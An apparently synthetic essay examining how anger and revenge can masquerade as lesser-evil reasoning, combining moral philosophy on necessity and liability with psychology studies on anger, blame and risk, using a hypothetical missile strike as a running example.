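# Anger, revenge and lesser-evil reasoning: motivated reasoning in high-stakes moral judgement

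## What a lesser-evil judgement claims, and how revenge can hide in it

A lesser-evil justification is the claim that someone may inflict a normally forbidden harm because doing so prevents a much greater harm that no less harmful option would prevent. People make this claim in war, policing and criminal justice, usually to defend something they would otherwise condemn, such as torturing a prisoner, bombing a house with civilians in it or passing an extremely harsh sentence. Moral philosophers ask when the claim is true, while psychologists ask how people come to believe it and whether anger or a desire for revenge sometimes produces a judgement that the person then defends as a sober comparison of harms.

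Suppose a bomb in a railway station kills forty people. Three days later the defence minister asks the cabinet to approve a missile strike on a house where, according to the intelligence service, the same group is preparing another bomb. Families live on the upper floors, and the minister expects about ten of them to die. She says this is terrible, but that the next bomb would kill many more, so the strike is the lesser evil. Her stated reason is to prevent the next bomb. Her operative reason, the consideration that moves her judgement, may be the same, or it may be wholly or partly to avenge the forty people already dead.

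### What the minister has to be right about

Her argument stands only if several things are true at once. The threat has to be real, and the strike has to have a fair chance of averting it. There must be no less harmful course, such as arresting the bomb-makers, that would do as well. And the lives at stake have to exceed the lives she would take by a wide margin, since the families upstairs have done nothing. In symbols, she should

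*act only if q × e × B > k × H, and no alternative does better,*

where q is the probability of the threat, e the chance that the act averts it, B the number of lives at stake, H the number of people harmed, and k the margin required.

Suppose the probability of a second bomb (q) is 50 per cent, the chance that the strike prevents it (e) is 40 per cent, and the likely death toll (B) is 150. The left-hand side of the formula is then 30 expected lives. With ten bystanders, the strike passes if k is 2 (30 against 20) and fails if k is 4 (30 against 40). Hardly anyone in the cabinet room would object to raising any one of q, e and B by a quarter. Raising all three by that much lifts the left-hand side to about 59, and the strike then passes at either value of k.

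One way to apply "no alternative does better" is to calculate q × e × B − k × H for every option, including doing nothing, which scores zero. A strike with a positive score still fails this test if a police raid scores higher. A dominated option, which does more harm than another and achieves no more of the stated aim, fails whatever the value of k.

The condition about alternatives also rules out other purposes. *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a philosophical paper about cases with several possible rescuers, explains that if defenders may inflict only the harm needed to avert a threat, they are inflicting it for that purpose and not, for example, as retribution. The paper also argues that other people's options count. If one person could stop an attacker by inflicting five units of harm and another could do it with three, the limit for both is three. So the minister has to consider what a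 neighbouring government could do by diplomatic pressure, as well as what her own air force could do. If she has no means of knowing that the neighbour would step in, the strike may be permissible on her evidence but impermissible on the facts. The paper separates these two verdicts, which is also useful when judging officials after the event.

*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) gives a much fuller account, with fourteen factors that bear on whether one person may harm another to avert a threat. Four of them correspond to q, e, B and H. Most of the rest concern how the harm comes about: whether the agent intends or merely foresees it, whether she does or allows it, and whether the person harmed bears any responsibility for the threat. In this short formula, k has to cover all of these.

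Rodin also restricts what may go into B. He imagines a surgeon driving through town at 200 miles per hour to keep a promise to his wife. The surgeon has a patient who needs an organ, and he reasons that if he kills a pedestrian he can use the organs, so the deaths will cancel out. Rodin argues that they do not, because good effects that flow from an unintended harm cannot help to justify that harm. He applies the principle to Israel's 2008 campaign in Gaza. During the campaign, he writes, a number of Israeli officials suggested that unintended harm to residents had made the operation more effective by discouraging support for future Hamas attacks. Rodin excludes that benefit from the calculation. If the minister adds to B that the deaths of ten neighbours will deter the district from sheltering bombers, she is counting a benefit that Rodin's principle excludes.

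### How wide the margin has to be

A strict consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes alone, would set k at 1. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* counts the categorical ban on killing the innocent among the strengths of their position. This ban, like those on torture and on killing civilians, is a moral line, meaning a constraint that ordinary gains do not override. Many deontologists still accept that such a constraint can be overridden if the stakes are high enough, a position known as threshold deontology. On this view it is wrong to kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three, but permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to save some much larger number. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* allows that an inherently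 wrong act might be right where refraining would be a much greater evil. Many opponents of torture reply that victims tell their torturers whatever they want to hear, which is an argument that e is small.

Nobody can measure k, but thought experiments give a rough idea of how it varies. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one trapped workman. Most deontologists think she may divert it, which puts k below 5 if q and e are both 1. Most of them also think she may not push the workman in front of the trolley to save the same five people, so k is higher for killing someone as a means than for killing someone as a side effect, though nobody knows how much higher. The minister can therefore claim the lower margin only if the families' deaths are a side effect that she would gladly avoid. If she wants them to suffer,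 she needs a wider margin to justify the same missile strike.

Rodin doubts that the margin for intentional killing is ever met outside fiction. He can hardly find a real case in which it was right to intentionally kill or gravely injure someone who bore no responsibility and would otherwise have come to no harm. He thinks one may burn an acre of somebody's land to stop a wildfire from taking five, but may not intentionally kill an innocent person to save five. In the best-known legal case, *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court rejected the necessity defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, although they could reasonably suppose that everyone would otherwise have died. Part of Rodin's explanation is that the landowner can be compensated for his loss but the cabin boy cannot.

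Philosophers also disagree about what follows when the inequality holds. Helen Frowe argues that in virtually all such cases one must act, because people have a duty to minimise harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. The more common view is that one may act or refrain. Its defenders can say that the reasons on each side balance only roughly, like the reasons for choosing a career in law or philosophy, so saving one extra life need not settle the matter. The formula uses "act only if", which is compatible with both views. A minister who tells parliament that she had no choice is implying, probably unintentionally, that she was required to act, as Frowe's view holds.

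### Liability

Unlike the families above them, the bomb-makers on the ground floor are liable, meaning that they have lost some of their claim not to be harmed through their own wrongful conduct. Jeff McMahan, whose book *Killing in War* (2009) shaped much of this debate, argues that a person is liable to attack if he is morally responsible for an objectively unjustified threat of harm. Rodin agrees that responsibility is necessary for liability but doubts that McMahan's condition is sufficient.

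Liability and lesser evil are separate arguments for harming someone. Rodin contrasts a defender who kills a murderous attacker with a man who knocks over a bystander, bruising his ribs, as he rushes to save an infant at the edge of a precipice. The defender does the attacker no wrong. The rescuer also acts rightly, but he infringes the bystander's rights and owes him an apology or some compensation. If fifty villains attack one victim, she may kill all fifty if she has to, because each is individually liable. A lesser-evil calculation instead adds the harms together. Rodin takes up McMahan's example of ten innocent prisoners guarded by 500 soldiers. He thinks that each soldier is liable but that killing all 500 would still be wrong, because even at a heavy discount 500 deaths are the greater evil. So the bomb-makers belong in H at a reduced weight, and the families belong there at full weight.

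McMahan holds that a person is liable in this sense only in relation to some good that harming him can achieve. In Rodin's example, a man wounded someone a year ago, and the victim is now dying of the wound and could survive only by killing the attacker and taking his organs. Rodin finds it unclear whether the attacker is liable to be killed for that purpose. An attacker may still be liable to punishment or to pay compensation, but those are other kinds of liability and need their own arguments.

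The defender's intention matters too. Rodin imagines a gangster who enters a bar to murder a rival, unaware that the rival is about to shoot an innocent man. A third party could justifiably have shot the rival to defend the innocent man. Rodin thinks the gangster had no such justification, although shooting the rival did the same good. If the gangster had foreseen this good effect without aiming at it, Rodin would give it some weight, but less than if he had been trying to save the man.

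### Motivated reasoning and rationalization

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants steers how they search for and weigh evidence. The standard account is still *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Kunda (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Any wish about the conclusion can supply a directional goal.

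Kunda argues that people cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough to support it. But their wishes bias what comes to mind. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than past failures, then form a theory about why a person of her sort succeeds, without noticing that she also knows things that would support the opposite view. Kunda borrows the term "illusion of objectivity" for this. A minister who wants the strike might remember the air raids that disrupted a bomb plot, forget the ones that hit an empty building, and believe throughout that she was following the evidence.

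To rationalize a judgement is to give reasons for it that did not produce it. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) gives four conditions: a person believes something, tries to justify the belief, comes to accept some justification as her rational grounds, and yet holds the belief because of causes very different from those grounds. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) connects this with motivated reasoning by requiring that a distorting factor, such as self-interest, both make the person favour the conclusion and bias her search for a justification. In the paper's example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in her change. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that the seller is a fool, that his papers have been wet, and that everybody keeps the extra. She would have thought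 it plainly wrong if she had seen a stranger pocket the money.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for rationalization. The first is whether the person would stay about as confident without the reasons she gives, either finding other reasons or giving up the attempt to justify herself. The second is whether the same reasons would stop seeming good enough to her if she no longer had the preference. They present these as diagnostic signs, not a definition, because a rationalizer sometimes stumbles on an excellent argument, and even a strongly motivated person may back down when she can find nothing plausible to say.

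Motivated reasoning and rationalization both differ from lying. A minister who thinks there is no second bomb and announces one anyway is lying to the cabinet. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from their definition of rationalization because the rationalizer must, at least weakly and for a time, accept the reasons she gives. A person can also have good reason to favour a conclusion in advance. Their example is a reader who looks for flaws in an ice cream manufacturers' study which found that ice cream prolongs life. Similarly, an official may reasonably distrust a ceasefire offer from a group that has broken three ceasefires.

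Honest error is harder to tell apart from motivated error. A minister who overestimates q may be angry, or she may have believed for years, on evidence that looked sound, that this group always strikes twice. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews this difficulty, known as the observational equivalence problem: people often already believe what they want to be true, so a wish and a prior belief predict the same biased verdict. Experimenters can separate the two to some extent. In a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, participants stated separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some of them without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues concede that this is only a partial answer, because people may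 hold a belief because of a wish, or the reverse. They also report that the basic motivated reasoning effect has replicated repeatedly across topics and designs. So there is good reason to think that wishes bias judgement in general, but it is much harder to establish that a wish biased a particular official's judgement in a particular case.

### Revenge, retribution and deterrence

Retribution is harming a wrongdoer because one thinks he deserves it, whatever the effects. Revenge is harming someone in return for a wrong to oneself or one's group, with a personal interest in his suffering. Deterrence is harming or threatening someone to prevent future wrongs, by him or by others who hear of it. All three motives can lead to the same act. People often use "retribution" and "revenge" interchangeably, and dictionaries do little to distinguish them.

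Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), drew five distinctions between retribution and revenge, which *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* (Levy, 2014) describes and disputes. First, retribution is for a wrong, whereas revenge may be for an injury or slight that wronged nobody. Second, the seriousness of the wrong limits retribution but need not limit revenge. Third, revenge is personal ("this is for what you did to my father"), while a judge needs no tie to the victim. Fourth, an avenger takes pleasure in the other's suffering, whereas someone exacting retribution may feel little, or may feel pleasure that justice has prevailed. Fifth, retribution commits the punisher to general principles that would require punishment in similar cases. An avenger makes no such commitment and need not even avenge every wrong done to himself.

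Critics have challenged most of these. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, finds Nozick's account convincing on the whole but rejects the idea that revenge by definition involves pleasure in suffering. That seems right, since a man can pursue a blood feud from a sense of obligation and enjoy none of it. A personal *interest* in the suffering is enough. Stainton (2006), in *Revenge*, needs only four elements: an agent, a recipient, a harm that the agent intends, and an earlier harm by the recipient that provoked it.

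Levy has a more basic objection. He thinks that the belief in just deserts grows out of a desire for revenge, and that Nozick has mainly shown that people use a politer word for revenge when the state carries it out. He argues that a prosecutor acts in place of the victim and shares the victim's motives. He opens with Michelle Knight, whom Ariel Castro held captive in Cleveland for eleven years. At Castro's sentencing, Knight told him that his hell was just beginning, and the judge gave him life in prison plus a thousand years. It would be hard to separate revenge from retribution in that courtroom, and few people would think less of Knight for it. Whether retribution can be a good reason for harming anyone is a separate question. Despite Levy's criticism, an observer can still check two of Nozick's distinctions by asking a person what the upper limit is and whether she would demand the same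 if the victims had been strangers.

The motives also differ in which facts are relevant to them. In *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, a study of why people punish, Rehren and Zisman sort such facts by purpose. The magnitude of the harm and the seriousness of the offence matter for retribution. The general frequency of the crime matters for deterrence, and the risk that this offender will reoffend matters for incapacitation, which means making him unable to offend. Publicity and the perceived chance of detection also matter for deterrence, because a penalty deters only people who have heard of it and think they might get caught. A legislator who wants to deter crime but shows no interest in publicity or detection probably has another motive as well.

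### Two test cases

The motives for punishing someone often support the same punishment, so it helps to look at cases where they can't. Suppose a government agency secretly ruins a retired war criminal's investments. If he blames the market and nobody outside the agency ever finds out, the punishment deters no one, including him. He still loses money that someone might think he deserves to lose, but an expressivist, who values punishment as a public statement of disapproval, would say that no statement has been made. Someone in the agency who wants revenge may be content, or may be bitterly disappointed that the man doesn't know who did it. Psychologists have built experiments around hidden punishments to separate these motives.

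Suppose that the man who planned the station bombing is lying paralysed in a hospital abroad and will never plan anything again. In his case q is zero, so nobody can kill him in defence of future passengers. Anyone who wants him dead has to argue that he deserves it or that his death would deter others, or else admit to wanting revenge.

| Motive | Facts that should matter | If nobody ever learns of the harm | If the target can do no more harm |
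|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Guilt, gravity of the wrong | Reason remains | Reason remains |
| Revenge | Who the victims were, whether the target suffers | Usually remains | Remains |
| Deterrence | Publicity, detection, how common the wrong is | Disappears | Remains, if others hear of it |
| Incapacitation | Risk that the target will act again | Remains | Disappears |

When the two cases are combined, so that the target is harmless and the killing would be secret, no forecast supports killing them. An official who still wants to go ahead is not comparing future harms.

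Intuitions about e can be tested in the same way. Daniel Statman, a philosopher, finds it puzzling that defensive harm should need any prospect of success. Rodin illustrates the puzzle with a case in which a victim cannot stop her attacker but could break his arm in the struggle. It sounds absurd to say that she would violate his rights by doing so. Rodin answers that hopeless resistance often does some good, by delaying the attack or making it less bad. But if it achieves nothing, he says, then defence cannot justify the broken arm, and he suspects that people who would allow it would also allow her to break the arm afterwards, in retribution. If he is right, people can believe they are endorsing self-defence when they are endorsing only retribution.

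### Revenge in the form of a forecast

Revenge passes as a lesser-evil calculation when a grievance determines the verdict but the reasons given are forecasts. The minister says that she wants the strike because q, e and B are high and H is low. If that is her real reason, her view should change with those numbers. If she learns that the bomb-makers have fled and only their relatives are in the house, she should call off the strike. If she still wants it and offers a new forecast, perhaps about deterring other groups, then her verdict is determining her forecasts. This is the first of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's tests, applied to the minister instead of Dana.

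Their other test keeps the forecasts the same and changes the grievance. The same intelligence service reports the same odds of a bomb with the same death toll, but the earlier attack took place in a distant country and the next one would too. The minister has the same power to prevent it, and doing so would kill the same ten bystanders. If she would now find the evidence too thin to justify killing ten people, then the forty deaths at home were affecting her judgement in a way that the evidence did not. There could be an innocent explanation, since governments owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners, and Rodin's list of factors includes duties of care. But while a special duty could justify a different margin, it could not make the same intelligence report more believable.

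Revenge takes this form when bystanders are going to die because no other argument is available for killing them. The minister can say openly that the bomb-makers deserve the strike, and many of her listeners will agree. But the families do not deserve it and have made no threat, so neither retribution nor liability gives her a reason to kill them. That leaves the lesser-evil argument, which depends entirely on forecasts. If Kunda is right that people need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, then a minister who wants the strike to avenge the forty dead will end up talking about the next bomb, and will very likely believe what she says. She does not need to invent anything, because intelligence estimates usually come as ranges, and at every step she can choose a figure that a calm colleague might also have chosen.

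## How anger changes the estimates behind a moral calculation

Anger could bias a minister's choice of figures in one direction. Psychologists have mostly studied this effect on one input at a time. Their participants judged careless parking attendants and forgetful treasurers rather than missile strikes, so applying the findings to cabinet decisions requires some extrapolation.

Anger is integral when it concerns the matter a person is deciding, and incidental when she carries it over from something unrelated. The minister's anger at the bombers is integral. If a colleague has leaked her private letters to a newspaper, her anger at him is incidental. Many experimenters prefer to induce incidental anger because it makes a mistake easy to recognise. The leak is no evidence about a second bomb, so if her anger about it changes her estimate of q, that change is a mistake. Integral anger is harder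 to assess, since the facts that make her angry may also be good evidence about the threat.

### Intent and blame

The probability of a second attack depends on what the people in the house intend, and much of what they do will be ambiguous. For example, a surveillance team might see a van deliver fertiliser, which could be for a bomb or an allotment.

Ask and Pina (2011), in *On Being Angry and Punitive*, tested how anger affects the way people judge an ambiguous act. They asked 143 students in Sweden to imagine one of three situations: an unfair boss taking credit for their work, a grandfather dying of cancer, or an uneventful day. Then, in what looked like a separate study, the students read about Jakob, the treasurer of a sports club, who had withdrawn money for renovations and failed to return the roughly $1,000 left over. Jakob said he had forgotten. The angry students rated his behaviour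 as more intentional than the neutral students did, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and were about 0.7 points more punitive. The sad students did not differ from the neutral ones, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result.

Ask and Pina also found that anger had no significant effect of its own on punishment once they took perceived intent and control into account. They think the angry students wanted a harsher penalty because they had come to see Jakob as a thief. If so, this kind of bias would be hard to notice in oneself, because it would feel like a response to what Jakob did. But the students answered all the questions in one sitting, so they may have wanted to punish him first and then judged his actions more intentional to fit that wish. The effects were also fairly small. The emotional stories accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in perceived intent,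 and that result only just reached statistical significance.

People can misjudge causes in a similar way even when no one tries to anger them. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke about a young man who has a traffic accident while hurrying home. Although his motive had no bearing on how the cars collided, participants thought he had done more to cause the accident if he was rushing to hide a vial of cocaine from his parents than if he wanted to hide their anniversary present.

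### Wrongdoers who get away with it

In *Sober Second Thought* (1998), Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock showed some participants a film clip that made them angry, then asked for judgements on unrelated tort cases in which someone's carelessness had injured another person. Some participants expected to have to justify their answers, while others answered anonymously. Anger at the film led the anonymous participants to judge the defendants more harshly. Those who expected to justify their answers were about as angry, but their anger affected their judgements much less, which is one reason to consider accountability as a remedy.

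The same team then tested whether the anger would still carry over if the film's villain had already been punished. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed students a scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. They told 27 students that he was caught and appropriately punished, and 29 that he was caught but escaped punishment on a technicality. Another 50 heard nothing about his fate, and 27 did not see the film. Everyone then judged four cases of negligence or recklessness. In one, a parking attendant hurrying to earn tips leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls down and puts someone in a wheelchair for six months.

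All three groups who saw the film were equally angry. But angrier people punished Bill and the other defendants more severely only in the group that thought the attacker had escaped punishment. In that group, differences in anger accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in punitiveness, compared with 3 per cent or less in each of the others. The group had only 29 people, so the true figure could be much lower. Ask and Pina object that Goldberg and colleagues relied on natural differences in how angry the film made people, so irritable people may just be more punitive. That can't be the whole explanation, because irritable people should then have been more punitive in the other groups too.

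The experiment also offers some evidence about how many facts angry people consider. In the negligence cases, whether the defendant meant any harm ought to affect the penalty. In the groups who heard that the attacker was punished, or heard nothing, perceived intent predicted the penalty whether or not the researchers allowed for anger. In the group who thought the attacker had got away, allowing for anger cut the coefficient for intent from 0.43 to 0.26, which was no longer statistically significant, and anger became the better predictor. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that these participants had stopped using intent to decide who deserved punishment. That is a strong claim for a drop of this size in so small a group, but it fits their account of the "intuitive prosecutor", who believes that offenders are going unpunished and sees little need to look closely at the next case.

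The bombers in the minister's case are still at large, so on this account her anger is especially likely to affect her other judgements. She may be harsher than usual towards the landlord who rented them the flat, or towards a group in another city that had nothing to do with the bombing.

### Certainty and risk

The chance that the strike works (e) is a forecast about the minister's own side, and one influential theory implies that anger will raise the minister's estimate of it. In the appraisal-tendency framework, which Lerner developed with Dacher Keltner, each emotion involves a characteristic view of events. An angry person tends to feel certain about what happened and to think that people controlled it, while a frightened person feels uncertain and at the mercy of circumstances. According to the theory, these outlooks carry over to new judgements, so anger and fear can have opposite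 effects even though both are unpleasant.

In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) reported that angry people made more optimistic estimates and took more risks than fearful people, who were pessimistic and avoided risk. Angry people resembled happy people more than fearful ones. The pattern appeared both in people with angry or fearful temperaments and in people whose anger or fear the researchers had induced. In one task, people chose between a programme that was sure to save some of the victims of a disease and a gamble that might save all of them or none. In another, they estimated their chances, compared with those of their peers, of events such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy.

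This wouldn't necessarily favour the strike. An optimistic minister would overestimate e, but she would also underestimate the danger of a second bomb, which would lower her estimate of q and weaken her argument. On this theory, her frightened colleagues would be the ones to exaggerate q.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four original experiments with 780 American adults in a preregistered study, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. People with angrier temperaments were more willing to gamble in the disease problem. They were slightly more pessimistic about their own futures (r = −0.15), because people prone to anger also tend to be fearful and unhappy. After the researchers adjusted for fear and happiness, angrier people were more optimistic.

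Even after the adjustment, angrier people were more optimistic only about good events. They gave themselves higher chances of bad events, such as developing cancer or having their car stolen, than calmer people gave themselves. If this pattern extended to the minister, anger would raise both q and e, because a second bomb is a bad event and a successful strike is, to her, a good one. But comparing one's own chances of cancer with those of one's peers is very different from estimating what a missile will achieve.

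Chambers (2024) titled his editorial recommendation of the replication *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which is a fair summary. The published abstract lists risk preference among the failures because fear did not predict it, but anger did. That relationship was weak. The raw correlation between anger and willingness to gamble was 0.10, and the researchers had designed the study to detect correlations of 0.12 or more. Lu and colleagues added hope, which the theory groups with fear because hopeful people feel uncertain and not fully in control. Hopeful people were more optimistic, so certainty and control may not explain the pattern.

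The replication left out the fourth experiment, in which Lerner and Keltner had induced the emotions, so it shows that angry people judge risks differently but not that becoming angry changes anyone's judgement. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, which Lu and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on that. It pooled experiments on incidental emotions and found that anger makes people more willing to choose risky and uncertain options, with no such effect for fear, sadness or positive emotions. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) got a different result when they induced five emotions in 307 students and gave them all the same questionnaire about taking risks. Students in a neutral state scored lowest, and being emotional in general raised scores. So anger probably makes people somewhat bolder, but other strong feelings may do the same.

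### The suffering of the target

H is a count of people, and anger can't easily change how many people live in a house, but it might change how much their suffering seems to matter. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, looked for a connection between outrage and dehumanization, or seeing someone as less than fully human. Across three studies, people in Australia and the United States read about crimes such as fraud, child molestation and the murder of nine people with a meat cleaver. They rated their own anger, disgust and contempt, and how much they agreed that the offender was, for example, "mechanical and cold, like a robot" or lacked self-restraint, "like an animal".

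The angrier people were, the more they dehumanized the offender, with correlations of 0.35, 0.29 and 0.35 in the three studies. Outrage and dehumanization each predicted support for harsher punishment, independently of the other and of the type or severity of the crime. Disliking the offender didn't explain this either. Participants were angry about the crime they were judging (integral anger), so in that respect these studies are closer to the minister's situation than the ones about Jakob or Bill.

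But these are correlations. A worse crime would make people angrier and also make the criminal look less human, even if neither reaction affected the other, and controlling for the type of crime removes only part of this problem. The questionnaire may also measure something other than dehumanization, since a reader who denies that a man with a meat cleaver was "refined and cultured" may just be describing him accurately.

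The offenders in these studies were also guilty, and liability can justify giving a guilty person's suffering less weight. Discounting the suffering of innocent people, such as the families upstairs, would corrupt a lesser-evil calculation, but Bastian and colleagues did not ask about the offenders' neighbours or relatives. Surveys about war come closer to addressing that question.

### The expected benefits of harming

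Anger may also work less directly, by making an act seem right, which then leads people to believe that it will do good. The main evidence for the second step comes from *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013), a survey of more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, forceful interrogation, stem cell research and the promotion of condoms to high-school students. Participants rated how right or wrong each policy was in itself, regardless of its consequences, and then assessed its harms and benefits. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. Few people held views such as that the death penalty is deeply wrong but an excellent deterrent, although the two beliefs are logically compatible.

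The same thing happened in an imaginary case where the consequences ought to be simple. Compared with people who found it acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, those who thought it wrong believed that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more. *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, a 2017 paper, reports two experiments in which participants did not treat the outcomes in such stories as certain, and their own probability estimates were correlated with their moral choices.

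All of this is compatible with good reasoning. People may oppose the death penalty because they think it doesn't work, and then say loosely that it is wrong in itself. To find out whether moral views can change factual ones, Liu and Ditto measured people's beliefs about capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing that it was either inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed people's moral views and also their beliefs about the death penalty's consequences. Those who read that it was wrong came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people, while those who read that it was right moved the opposite way on both points.

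Liu and Ditto call this motivated consequentialism. Some of the effect may not be motivated, since a reader could take a persuasive essay as a sign that well-informed people oppose the death penalty and infer that it probably doesn't work. But Liu and Ditto's explanation is at least as plausible, and it fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

The effect also applies to people who disapprove of a harmful act. A cabinet colleague who finds it abhorrent to bomb a family home will be inclined to think that the strike would fail, that the intelligence is poor and that the arrest squad is capable. She may be right about all of these, but her disapproval would incline her to believe them even if they were false. So a calm or squeamish cabinet isn't necessarily accurate. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, extend the argument to politics, where each side tends to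 believe that the policy it finds morally right is also the one that works. On the Cultural Cognition Project blog, the legal scholar Dan Kahan suggests that cost-benefit arguments are especially easy to fit to a preferred conclusion because they depend on disputed conjectures about how people will behave. He suspects that careful, reflective people are better at doing this.

A person can also change k by applying a principle in one case and relaxing it in another. In a 2009 study by Uhlmann and others, which Ringel and colleagues describe, American conservatives were more forgiving when an American military action caused unintended civilian deaths than when an Iraqi action did. Liberals judged the two alike, but in a different scenario they were more willing to sacrifice a white man than a black man to save a hundred people.

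None of these experiments made anyone angry, so the first step, from anger to moral approval, needs separate evidence. Ringel and colleagues cite research that followed people over time and found that strong emotions about an issue led them to see it in more moral terms, which led to stronger emotions. The minister's anger could plausibly inflate the forecast in this way, but researchers have tested the two steps in different studies on different topics.

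### A strike and an arrest

An invented example shows how much these shifts could matter. Suppose the house is larger, so a strike would kill 20 bystanders, and the attack the cabinet fears would kill 100 people. A calm analyst puts the probability of the attack at 50 per cent and the chance that the strike prevents it at 30 per cent. The strike would then save an expected 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 lives but kill 20 people, so it fails even if k is 1.

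Small changes in the estimates can change this. If the analyst moves q to 0.6 and e to 0.35, the expected saving is 21 lives and the strike passes at k = 1. Suppose an angry minister reads the fertiliser delivery as proof of intent and is very confident in her air force, so she puts q at 0.7 and e at 0.6. The expected saving is then 42 lives, which would justify the strike at k = 1 or k = 2 but not at k = 3, which requires 60. If anger makes her optimistic about the threat, as Lerner and Keltner's theory suggests, she might instead lower q to 0.4 and keep e at 0.6. The expected saving would then be 24 lives, which is still enough at k = 1.

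A wide margin therefore gives some protection against biased forecasts, provided she also counts the bystanders' deaths at full weight. If she gives them half weight, 20 deaths count as 10, and the 42 lives saved exceed the 30 required at k = 3.

So far the only alternative to the strike has been doing nothing. Suppose the police could also raid the house. The raid would have a 25 per cent chance of preventing the attack, and the expected number of bystander deaths would be two. The scores below are expected lives saved minus k times the deaths caused. For simplicity, assume the angry minister still puts the raid's chance of success at 25 per cent.

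| Option and estimates | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, calm (q = 0.5, e = 0.3) | −5 | −25 | −45 |
| Arrest, calm (q = 0.5, e = 0.25) | 10.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Strike, angry (q = 0.7, e = 0.6) | 22 | 2 | −18 |
| Arrest, angry (q = 0.7, e = 0.25) | 15.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

On the calm estimates, the arrest is better whatever the margin, because the strike would save another 2.5 expected lives while causing 18 more deaths. On the angry estimates, the strike scores higher at k = 1, but at k = 2 it scores 2 against 13.5 for the arrest. The strike's score at k = 2 is still positive, so a minister who accepted every figure in the table could wrongly judge the strike justified if nobody mentioned the arrest.

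Whether anger makes people overlook alternatives is less clear. According to a Heterodox Academy blog post, affective intelligence theory holds that angry people fall back on familiar responses, whereas anxious people search more widely for information and are more open to new solutions. If that is right, leaders who usually answer bombings with air strikes are especially likely to overlook a police response when they are angry. But this is a prediction of the theory, and much weaker evidence than an experiment in which angry people considered fewer options.

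### Whether the findings hold up

Studies of emotion and moral judgement have a mixed record, and the best-documented disappointment concerns disgust. In the 2000s and early 2010s, psychologists published experiments in which unrelated disgust, from a bad smell for example, made people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled fifty published and unpublished studies. The average effect was small, at d = 0.11 (about a tenth of a standard deviation), and fell to −0.01, effectively zero, after they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. They thought that common flaws in the experiments made even the uncorrected figure an upper limit.

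This should lower confidence in the experiments on anger and blame, which used a similar method. Ask and Pina tested 143 students and Goldberg and colleagues tested 133, and each team divided them into several groups. Small studies that reach significance tend to overstate effects, so the true effects are probably smaller than these papers report. The evidence on anger and risk is stronger because it includes a meta-analysis and a large registered replication, although the replication gave only partial support.

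There is also reason to expect anger to affect moral judgement more than disgust does. Landy and Goodwin point out that people can feel disgust, for instance at a decaying corpse, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Anger usually comes with the thought that someone has committed an offence, and that thought could easily affect a judgement of blame even if the feeling alone would not.

It also makes the anger experiments harder to interpret. Ask and Pina's angry students had just imagined working for an exploitative boss, so either their anger or the thought of injustice could have made them suspicious of Jakob. The results of Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the thought matters a great deal. Their three film groups were equally angry, but anger went with harsher punishment only among people who believed that a guilty man had escaped justice. The researchers considered whether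 these participants had thought the courts too lenient and been strict to compensate. They rejected this explanation because nobody reported seeing a connection between the film and the negligence cases, though people may not always notice such a connection. The distinction makes little practical difference for the minister, because she is angry and also believes that the guilty have escaped.

It is harder to generalise from incidental anger to integral anger, which is about the case being judged. If anger about an imaginary boss can affect how people judge a treasurer, anger about forty murders may well have a much larger effect on how they judge the murderers, because integral anger is often stronger and people have less reason to set it aside as irrelevant. But people may also think harder when lives are at stake, and some of the difference between an angry official and a calm one may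 come from what the angry one knows. To isolate the effect of anger, an experimenter would have to make people angry about the case without telling them anything new about it. That is difficult because the usual way to make someone angry about a bombing is to describe what happened to the victims, and those details may help predict what the bombers would do next.

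## Punishment: the reasons people give and the reasons that move them

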